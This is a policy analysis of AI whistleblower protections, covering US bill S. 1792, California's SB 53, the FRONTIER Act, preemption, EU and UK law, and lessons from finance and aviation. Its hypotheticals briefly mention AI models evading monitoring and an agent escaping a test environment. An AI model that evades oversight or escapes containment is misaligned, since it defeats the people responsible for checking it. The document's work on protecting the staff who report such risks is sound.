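S. 1792 would cover current and former employees and contractors of almost any employer. For instance, a nurse could report a hospital's dangerous use of AI to prioritise patients. The bill excludes common products that merely contain AI, such as word processors. An engineer with no safety duties would have the same protection as a member of the safety team, unlike under SB 53.

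She could take her report to:

- the appropriate regulatory official, the US attorney general, or a regulatory or law enforcement agency
- any member or committee of Congress
- a supervisor
- anyone else working for her employer who she reasonably believes can investigate the problem or act on it

The bill would also protect people who testify or help in a related investigation by Congress or one of these agencies. It does not limit "regulatory or law enforcement agency" to federal bodies, so the term probably includes California's attorney general. It is less clear whether the term includes a foreign regulator such as the EU's AI Office.

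The list omits newspapers and outside safety organisations. Leaving out outside organisations could produce odd results now that evaluators work inside AI companies. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, so its researchers at Anthropic probably do not work "for the employer", and an employee who confided in them might have no protection. An employee who confided in Accenture's evaluators, whom Anthropic pays, might have a better argument for protection.

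Congress has given federal employees broader protection. The law that Chambers relied on can protect disclosures to the press, unless another law specifically forbids releasing the information. S. 1792 uses that law's standard of danger but limits who can receive a protected disclosure. As under SB 53, an AI researcher who spoke to a newspaper would have no protection, even if an agency had ignored her earlier report.

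### From a complaint to a courtroom

If an AI company dismissed a researcher three weeks after she warned a member of Congress about a model, she would first complain to the Labor Department under S. 1792, and the department would have to notify the company. It would then follow a procedure that Congress wrote for aviation workers, including the contributing-factor test that SB 53 also uses.

If the department's investigators found reasonable cause to believe her, they could order the company to take her back. The company could ask for a hearing, but it would have to reinstate her in the meantime. If the department had not reached a final decision within 180 days, and she had not delayed it in bad faith, she could take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury trial.

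| Step | Time limit | Source of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complain to the Labor Department | 90 days after the retaliation | The aviation procedure |
| Move the case to court | Once 180 days have passed without a final decision | S. 1792 |
| Last date for the court action | 6 years after the retaliation, or 3 years after she knew or should have known the material facts | S. 1792 |
| Absolute limit for the court action | 10 years after the retaliation | S. 1792 |

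These limits are hard to reconcile. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) describes the bill as giving whistleblowers six years to file a claim. But a whistleblower can sue only after complaining to the Labor Department, and the bill sets no deadline of its own for that complaint, so the 90 days in the aviation procedure would seem to apply. A researcher who spent four months looking for a new job before seeing a lawyer could lose her claim even though she appeared to have more than five years left.

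Even someone who complained in time might not get six years. The three-year limit starts when she knows the facts, and most people know at once that they have lost their job. The six-year limit would mainly help someone who discovers much later that her old employer blacklisted her, but she would still have to persuade the Labor Department to accept a complaint after the 90-day deadline.

The mismatch probably comes from combining two older laws. The six-, three- and ten-year limits match those in the Dodd-Frank Act, which lets employees go straight to court. The route through the Labor Department resembles the one in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which also uses the aviation procedure but gives employees 180 days to file a complaint. Congress could fix most of the problem with one sentence setting a longer deadline.

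### What she could win, and what she could not sign away

Under S. 1792, an employee who won her case would get her job back with the same seniority, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes her legal costs. The bill does not mention equity, though its treatment could matter more to AI staff than the doubling of salary. A court might count the shares she would have earned as lost pay and double their value, or award them only as ordinary compensation. According to Legal 500, the bill offers no financial reward for reporting, unlike the SEC's programme.

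No contract, company policy or condition of employment could remove these rights, and a company could not make an employee go through arbitration first. An exit agreement like OpenAI's old one therefore could not stop a former employee from taking a protected concern to Congress. As under the EU's Directive, it might still stop her from criticising the company in public.

The bill also bans discrimination in the terms of "post-employment". If a private company excluded a former employee from a share sale because she had made a protected report, she could argue that this was retaliation under this provision, though her argument would be untested. Former OpenAI staff worried about this kind of punishment.

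### Stuck in committee

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with two other Republicans, Marsha Blackburn and Josh Hawley, and three Democrats, Chris Coons, Amy Klobuchar and Brian Schatz. Grassley's office argued in its announcement, *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, that restrictive severance and non-disclosure agreements discourage AI staff from talking to the federal government.

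Senator Chuck Grassley chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, but the bill went to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions, which Bill Cassidy chairs. According to Grassley's office, 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center and Encode, wrote to Cassidy in support. The groups argued that employees, rather than regulators, have consistently been among the first to warn about the technologies they build. Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 1792*, showed no further action as of June 2026.

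That month Grassley and Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali and colleagues thought this gave the protections their best chance of a vote. There is no known report that negotiators have included them in the final bill.

In late September Grassley tried to pass S. 1792 by unanimous consent, a fast procedure that a single senator can block. The attempt failed, and Legal 500 described the bill as still pending in November. No known report names the senator who objected or gives a reason.

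Lau and colleagues report that Republican senators stopped two AI safety bills that month. One was probably John Kennedy's bill to require a "kill switch" in advanced AI models, and S. 1792 may have been the other. Rand Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because he thought Congress should understand the technology before imposing broad requirements, and he proposed a committee to study the risks, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). His argument would be weaker against S. 1792, which sets no technical requirements and would help Congress hear from the people who understand the technology best.

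The failed attempt is also only weak evidence that many senators oppose the bill. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) reports that senators from both parties blocked bills on subjects as different as children's online safety and fraud enforcement in their last week before the election campaign.

The current Congress has almost no time left to pass these bills. A new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*), and any bill that has not become law by then lapses. Supporters can reintroduce the same text, but it will get a new number and start again in committee.

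*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers, with 56 of the 100 Senate seats. A Democrat will therefore take over the committee that has held the bill since 2025. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so supporters will still need some Republicans, and the bill's bipartisan origins should help. President Trump, who has preferred voluntary arrangements such as the White House accord, could also veto the bill.

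### Secrets, vague standards and remaining gaps

AI companies have made no widely known, detailed public objections to S. 1792, but they have reasons for concern. One is that employees might reveal valuable secrets. The bill contains no rule on trade secrets, and it allows reports to any member of Congress. The Constitution protects members from lawsuits over what they say in debate, so a careless member could read out a confidential training method without having to pay the company for the damage.

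The bill protects only a "lawful act" of providing information about a vulnerability or violation, so it would not cover someone who took unrelated files. Many warnings can also be given without revealing valuable secrets. For example, the engineer who found the shared password could report it without explaining how the company trained its model.

But the word "lawful" could also hurt an honest employee. The immunity in the Defend Trade Secrets Act may not apply if the danger she reports breaks no law. A company could then argue that she acted unlawfully by showing an official a trade secret as evidence, and so lost the protection of S. 1792. Congress could fix this by extending the immunity to every confidential report to an official that the bill covers.

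S. 1792 would penalise a company only for retaliation, not for choosing the wrong response to a danger. A company can avoid retaliating without deciding who was right about the model. This addresses another complaint companies could make, that they cannot know what an "appropriate" response is because competent safety teams may disagree about whether a model needs another month of testing.

A fairer complaint is that the bill could make it harder to dismiss employees for legitimate reasons. An employee who expects to lose her job for poor work could make a report first, and her employer would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A large AI company should have the records to prove this, but the bill also covers small businesses that may not. The Labor Department could order someone who complained frivolously or in bad faith to pay the employer's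 legal fees, but only up to $1,000.

Other critics want stronger protection. Sayidali and colleagues, who include Karl Koch of AIWI, consider S. 1792 the strongest proposal so far but argue that it does not address all the pressures that keep AI staff quiet. They want Congress to close the gaps with tools already in other federal whistleblower laws.

S. 1792 would make waivers of the rights it grants unenforceable, but it would not let an agency fine a company for putting one in a contract. An employee who did not know the law might therefore obey the waiver anyway. By contrast, the SEC's Rule 21F-17 lets the agency penalise the wording itself, as it did with Monolith. S. 1792 also would not require companies to tell staff about their rights or provide an anonymous internal channel, as SB 53 does for covered employees.

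These additions would give companies more paperwork, and an agency would have to enforce them. Leaving them out would matter more to a junior contractor who has only the contract to go by than to a researcher with a good lawyer.

### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), they later divided it into separate bills. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, contains the safety rules for companies that train the most capable models. Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined package could reach the House floor in December.

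Trahan reworked the bill in November, but Obernolte had not yet agreed to her changes, according to Lau and colleagues' November roundup. Anthropic had meanwhile sent its own draft to a few congressional offices. Politico obtained a copy in October, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

| | FRONTIER Act as introduced | Trahan's November version | Anthropic's leaked draft |
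|---|---|---|---|
| Employee protection | None reported | None reported | None reported |
| Risk reporting | Companies publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review | Also covers more incidents, with disclosure and audits when AI helps build new models | Registered outside evaluators report imminent risks within 72 hours |
| State laws | Bars state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting | Displaces only less stringent state laws | Displaces some state laws, including SB 53 |

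The Great American AI Act included whistleblower protections, according to Sayidali and colleagues, but it is unclear which of the later bills contains them.

Employee protection would make either plan for risk reporting work better. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company would report its own incidents, and its staff would often be the first to know if it left one out. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would report imminent risks, but only those they found out about. If an engineer told the evaluators about a bad test result that her managers had withheld from them, neither the draft, as reported, nor S. 1792 would clearly protect her.

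Anthropic's 72-hour rule also covers only imminent risks, so it might not apply to a gradual problem, such as a company's declining ability to monitor its models' reasoning. Trahan's proposed disclosures about AI systems that help build their successors could reveal such a problem earlier, but her summary would first have to be turned into detailed legal duties.

### What preemption would do to employees' rights

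Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law on the same subject. Companies have an interest in it because one national rule is easier to follow than fifty. In December 2025, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge "onerous" state AI laws and consider withholding some funds from states that have them. The administration argued that differing state rules made it harder to compete with China, according to *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026). Congress can override a state law, which an executive order cannot do on its own.

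Federal opposition can stop a state bill even without preemption. A Utah bill would have required large developers to publish safety plans and given whistleblowers a right to sue. In February 2026 the White House told the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill had cleared a state House committee without dissent, but it died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

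Obernolte and Trahan's June draft would have blocked state laws on how companies build AI models. The ban would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it. In response, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states warned that technology companies would use the provision to challenge state laws in court. Senate negotiators also considered overriding state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026). The Senate's bipartisan safety talks had stalled by the end of September, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

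Preemption could weaken employee protection even if the federal law does not mention employees. If Congress cancelled California's requirement to follow a safety framework, a covered employee who revealed a skipped test would no longer be reporting a violation of SB 53. She might still be protected if the skipped test created a catastrophic danger, but that is much harder to show.

A federal duty could replace the one she lost. California's general whistleblower statute covers violations of federal as well as state law, so it would protect her if the FRONTIER Act required the test and she told a suitable recipient. S. 1792 would do the same for staff in other states, because a breach of the FRONTIER Act would be an "AI violation". Passing both bills would therefore protect employees much better than passing either one alone. If Congress passed only the FRONTIER Act, staff in states with weak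 whistleblower laws could still have little protection for reporting a breach of it.

Anthropic's draft poses a greater risk to existing protections. Wiblin argues that it would bar states from requiring companies to publish safety plans, report incidents or get independent evaluations, and so would undo most of the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. Anthropic had supported SB 53 a year earlier, though it could consistently prefer a national law now. As reported, the draft would replace duties on companies partly with duties on outside evaluators, so employees would have fewer company violations to report.

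As Wiblin understood them, the changes Anthropic promised after the leak would let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches. Neither change would restore states' power to make companies report incidents.

Trahan's November version is safer for employees because it would leave stronger state laws in place, but courts would have to decide which laws are stronger. SB 53 gives companies 15 days to report most incidents, so a federal deadline of 72 hours would be stricter. But SB 53 also requires an anonymous internal channel, which no published summary of the FRONTIER Act mentions. California could keep the channel and lose only its slower deadline if judges compared the laws provision by provision, but they might strike down both the channel and the deadline if they compared each law as a whole.

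## How promises and laws compare in practice

Suppose a researcher on an AI company's safety team learns from an internal email that the company will start using a new model for its own research next week. The company's published safety framework promises to test every new model for the ability to evade monitoring, but managers have decided to skip the test this time. She raises this with her manager before the model goes into use, and the company goes ahead anyway. Over the following months she reports it to the company's anonymous line, then to a public authority, then to an outside evaluator who works with the company, and finally to a journalist.

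The table shows whether each regime would protect the researcher from punishment for each report. In this hypothetical case, the company has a reporting policy like OpenAI's and is large enough for all of SB 53's duties to apply. The researcher is based in San Francisco for SB 53 and the federal bill (S. 1792), in Munich for EU law, and in London for UK law. She gives accurate facts and accepts no payment.

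| She tells | Policy like OpenAI's | SB 53 | EU law | UK law | S. 1792, if enacted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her manager | Promised | Uncertain until the company skips the test | Uncertain outside the official channel | Yes | Uncertain |
| The anonymous line | Promised | Yes | Yes, for a suspected AI Act breach | Yes | Yes, for a specific danger |
| A public authority | Promised | Yes, for the attorney general or a federal authority | Yes, for a suspected AI Act breach | Yes, if the subject is within its remit | Yes, for a specific danger |
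| An outside evaluator | No, unless the company authorised it | No | Probably not, unless she could also go public | Possibly, if it was reasonable | Probably not |
| A journalist | No, except where EU law protects it | No | If the authority did not act in time, or in an emergency | Possibly, if it was reasonable | No |

### Why the answers differ

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) covers reports to colleagues and officials more simply than any of the laws. It lists noncompliance with the company's safety framework as an example of a safety concern, and the researcher would need only a reasonable belief that the concern needed more attention. But a promise gives weaker protection than a law because, as AIWI warns, internal policies usually create no enforceable rights.

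Her warning to her manager is the most useful of the five reports, because the company could still run the test. It is also the one that SB 53 may not protect. The wording on FindLaw covers information that a developer "has violated" its duties, but the company has not skipped the test yet. She might still be protected if a judge decided that the plan to skip it already broke the framework, or if she could show that the plan created a catastrophic danger. UK law also covers failures that are likely to happen, and EU law covers breaches that are very likely to happen.

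In Munich, the European Union's Whistleblower Directive protects internal reports made through a company's reporting channel, but her conversation with her manager may not count as one. She also has to link the skipped test to a duty under the AI Act, which is harder if the company uses the model only internally, since the Act may not apply before release.

The *Employment Rights Act 1996* can protect the London researcher for reporting a breach of a legal obligation, even if the breach happens abroad and the obligation comes from another country's law. If her employer is subject to SB 53, she can argue that skipping the test broke California law. British law might then protect her for telling a newspaper about the breach, although SB 53 itself would not protect a colleague in San Francisco who did the same.

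S. 1792 would not cover the broken promise itself, so the employee would have to show a substantial and specific danger and a failure "to appropriately respond" to it. *AWPA Suggested Amendments* (2026), by AIWI and the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment (CARMA), asks Congress to delete the words about responding because they are undefined and could require employees to prove a second thing. The words are mainly a problem for her first report, because by the time she goes to an authority, she can cite a warning that the company disregarded.

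Neither SB 53 nor S. 1792 lists evaluators among the people an employee may tell about a skipped test, although an evaluator may understand the test better than an official would and may already have agreed to keep the company's secrets. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the law also gives companies that test models no protection from retaliation, even if they help a government investigation.

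In London, she could tell the evaluator or the journalist because she has already told her employer, but a tribunal would still consider whether each disclosure was reasonable. One factor would be whether it broke a duty of confidentiality that the company owed to someone else, such as a customer. A private conversation with an expert would be easier to justify than a newspaper story.

The Munich researcher would normally have to wait until the authority's deadline had passed before going to the press. A private conversation with an evaluator is not a report to an authority, and it is unclear whether it counts as a public disclosure. OpenAI's European appendix treats telling a civil-society organisation as public disclosure, so she would be safest meeting the same conditions that apply to talking to a journalist.

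### If the company had published no framework

If the company had never published a framework, SB 53 would still protect her. The California law requires large developers to publish one that covers internal use, so she could report the missing framework as a violation.

She would lose this protection at a smaller frontier developer, which has no duty to publish a framework. SB 53 would then protect her only if she had reasonable cause to believe that the untested model posed a catastrophic danger, and it would not protect a colleague whose job did not concern such risks. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI classified xAI as a frontier developer but not a large one. xAI is probably a large one now that SpaceX owns it, because the law counts the revenue of affiliated companies.

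California's attorney general would also have less power to act on the researcher's report because, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, he has no clear mandate to intervene when a danger breaks no law. Even if she kept her job, her report could lead to no action.

The London researcher would lose her argument about California law if her employer had no duty to publish a framework. She would then have to show that her information tended to reveal a likely danger to someone's health or safety. In Munich, her legal argument would still hold because the duty to assess risks comes from the AI Act, but she would lose useful evidence that the company once thought the test necessary.

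The other two columns would change little. S. 1792 concerns the danger, regardless of what the company has promised, and OpenAI's policy covers gaps in testing even if no framework mentions them. However, she could no longer allege that someone had intentionally broken the framework. OpenAI might treat such a breach as misconduct, so without that allegation she would probably lose the formal investigation and the 30-day deadline for an update.

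Bullock and Arnold warned California's advisers in 2025 against protecting only reports that reveal a breach of company policy. Such a law would discourage companies from adopting strong policies, because each promise would create another possible breach for staff to report. SB 53 reduces this problem by making a framework compulsory, but a company can still lower its legal risk by promising fewer tests. A law that protects reports of danger avoids this incentive, but employees must guess whether a judge will find the danger serious enough.

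### How whistleblower laws have worked in finance

Legal protection may not help an AI employee much in practice. Whistleblower laws for AI staff are too new to have produced useful evidence, but researchers have studied similar laws in finance for decades.

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2010) examined 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004 and identified who had brought them to light. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the SEC, even though finding fraud is part of the job for both of those groups. The employee share is much lower than the 43% that a whistleblower advocacy group reported, but it comes from a more transparent method.

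Among employees who reported fraud and whose names were known, 82% said that they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or seen their responsibilities change significantly as a result. The study covers only frauds that came to light, so it cannot show how many employees stayed silent, or how many reported a problem internally and had it fixed.

Dyck and his colleagues also found evidence that rewards encourage employees to reveal fraud. Under the False Claims Act, people who reveal fraud against the US government can receive a share of the money it recovers. Healthcare companies get much of their revenue from the government, so their staff can often claim these rewards. Employees revealed 41% of the frauds in healthcare, compared with 14% in other industries. Rewards may not explain the whole difference, because healthcare fraud may also be easier for ordinary staff to see, for example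 in false bills.

Protection from retaliation has a less encouraging record. Richard Moberly (2007), in *Unfulfilled Expectations*, studied more than 700 US Labor Department decisions from the first three years of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Employees won 3.6% of cases at the investigation stage and 6.5% of those that went on to a hearing. Moberly concluded that officials had read the law too narrowly and sometimes misapplied it. Some employees lost because they missed the filing deadline, then 90 days, or because the Act did not cover their employer.

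These figures do not mean that the law failed more than 90% of honest whistleblowers, because some complaints were surely weak and an employee who settles may get much of what she wanted without an official victory. The law may also have deterred some managers from retaliating, which complaint counts don't measure. Congress has since doubled the filing deadline to 180 days, but S. 1792 would send AI employees' complaints to the same department and appears to bring back the 90-day limit, so its supporters should take Moberly's findings seriously.

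Even complaints that fail may change how companies behave. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness*, Jaron Wilde (2017) used retaliation complaints to the Labor Department to identify companies whose staff had alleged financial wrongdoing. These companies became less likely to misreport their accounts than similar companies, and the effect lasted at least two years. The result fits the idea that managers behave better when they know staff will speak up, although the companies may have been reacting to other pressures at the same time.

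In the 2023 financial year, the SEC's whistleblower reward programme received 18,354 tips and awarded nearly $600 million to 68 people, including $279 million to one person. Most tips therefore earn nothing, although awards usually relate to tips from earlier years. These totals don't show how many frauds the SEC would have found by itself. *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Andrew Call and colleagues, 2018) offers better evidence by comparing enforcement cases with and without whistleblowers. Cases with whistleblowers began sooner and ended in larger penalties and longer prison sentences. Whistleblowers may have been drawn to the worst frauds, which would explain part of the difference.

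### What carries over to AI companies

The finding that insiders expose hidden wrongdoing should apply well to AI companies, because their internal models are even harder for outsiders to examine than corporate accounts. The findings on protection and rewards are less certain to apply.

AI staff who report a risk are easier to identify than bankers who do. A tip about accounting at a large bank could come from hundreds of people, but perhaps six people know that an AI company skipped a particular test. If a regulator asks about that test, managers can make a good guess at who reported it. Confidential channels therefore protect AI researchers less than they protect bankers, and rules against retaliation matter more. Managers could also punish someone close to the researcher. The Institute for Law & AI notes that couples in the San Francisco Bay Area often both work in AI. The EU's Directive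 protects relatives, but SB 53 does not.

High pay can make an employee more or less willing to report risks. A well-known researcher can afford a lawyer and may quickly find another job, so she may be more willing to speak up than a junior accountant. But she may also have far more equity to lose, and her employer may face only a small penalty for retaliating. California's maximum penalty of $10,000 would not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, though a lawsuit could cost it more.

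Rewards paid as a share of penalties, as the SEC's are, would attract AI staff only if the penalties were large. The maximum penalty for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so even a 30% share would be at most $300,000, far less than the equity Daniel Kokotajlo risked when he refused OpenAI's exit agreement. European fines could fund larger rewards, but the Directive does not require governments to offer any.

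Whistleblower rewards also suit reports of fraud better than warnings of danger. The SEC pays whistleblowers after it has collected a penalty, usually for something that has already happened. A researcher who persuades her company to run a safety test it had skipped may prevent a disaster, but there would be no penalty to fund her reward. A reward programme for AI would need to pay for useful warnings as well as successful prosecutions, and someone would have to decide which warnings were useful.

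### Aviation's confidential reports

American aviation has a system for reporting risks that depends on neither rewards nor lawsuits. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots did not receive the warning.

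The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System has received about two million since then.

A pilot, air traffic controller or mechanic sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts can call her with questions. They then remove her name and other identifying details, look for patterns, and warn the industry about hazards. The FAA may not use the report to punish her unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of her mistake another way, it will usually waive the penalty as long as the mistake was unintentional, she reported it within ten days and she has no recent violations.

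Aviation's reporting system gives people a reason to report problems before anyone is hurt. That would be valuable in AI, where SB 53 mostly requires companies to report incidents after someone has suffered harm. If an engineer misconfigured a test environment and an agent briefly escaped, she could tell a neutral body, which could warn other developers about the weakness. It would matter who received the reports, because AI staff might distrust a regulator that was also suing their employer, just as pilots distrusted the FAA.

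Aviation's model would help the researcher with the skipped test less than it helps pilots, who mostly report their own mistakes or hazards they have met and fear the regulator. She wants to report her managers' decision and fears her employer, which NASA's system has no power to restrain. NASA can also publish a useful report without revealing who wrote it, because thousands of flights resemble one another. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so a report detailed enough to be useful might reveal both the company and the person. An AI version would have to keep more of its reports confidential and would still need a law against retaliation.

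The number of reports cannot prove that NASA's reporting system made flying safer. People choose whether to report, so NASA cannot use the totals to measure how often mistakes happen. Airlines also improved their aircraft and training over the same decades.

### Context, candour and who should judge

The best argument for voluntary channels is that colleagues are often better placed than officials to judge a technical dispute. To decide whether a skipped test matters, someone has to know what it measures, whether another test covers the same danger and what the model will be allowed to do. OpenAI makes this case when it calls resolving safety concerns "a high context endeavor". An official reading a two-page complaint might miss a good reason for skipping the test, or overestimate the danger.

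Safety researchers also need to be able to say "I think this could go badly wrong" before they can prove it. If managers expect every such remark to become evidence in a lawsuit, they may invite fewer people to meetings, write less down and ask lawyers to review what is said. A law meant to expose risks could then make staff less likely to discuss them.

Some evidence suggests that internal channels can work. Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch's *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020) analysed well over a million reports that employees of US public companies had made through systems run by NAVEX, the firm that also supplies Anthropic's anonymous channel. Companies that received more reports later faced fewer lawsuits and smaller government fines. Companies that listen to staff may be better run in other ways, which could explain the difference. The companies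 were also subject to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires an anonymous channel for accounting complaints and bans retaliation. The study therefore supports internal channels backed by law but provides little evidence about promises alone.

The best argument for binding law is that a company should not judge an accusation against itself. If an employee reports a skipped test, the colleagues who know the most about it may be the ones who decided to skip it. OpenAI, for instance, decided for itself that dismissing three safety researchers in October was not retaliation.

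These arguments are mostly about different decisions. The need for context is a good reason to let specialists inside the company discuss first whether the model is safe, but a poor reason to let the company decide whether it punished someone for asking. A court can decide why the researcher lost her job without deciding whether the model was dangerous. It would compare her treatment with that of her colleagues, read what her managers wrote and ask whether she had reasonable grounds for her belief. American judges already hear such cases from nuclear plants and airlines, which can be just as technical.

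The separation is not perfect, because a judge may need to hear experts disagree about the test to decide whether her belief was reasonable. The company may also have a genuine complaint about the quality of her work that only specialists can assess. These disputes make cases slow and expensive, but the company is still not a neutral judge of its own conduct. The loss of candour is a more serious problem, though an employer with clear reasons for its decisions has less to fear from a record of them. Staff may also speak more freely if they know that someone outside the company can protect them.

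Law therefore protects reports to managers and officials better than promises do, and promises are most useful for reports to recipients that American law omits. A company can also use a promise to create legal rights. Under the *Employment Rights Act 1996*, a worker who follows her employer's authorised procedure for reporting to someone outside the company has the same protection as if she had told the employer. The European Union's Directive similarly allows an outside body to run a company's internal reporting channel. If a developer named its evaluator in its reporting procedure, the researchers in London and Munich could report to the evaluator with the same protection as if they had reported to the company. The developer could write the same right into the employment contract of their colleague in San Francisco, so that it could not withdraw the right without her agreement.
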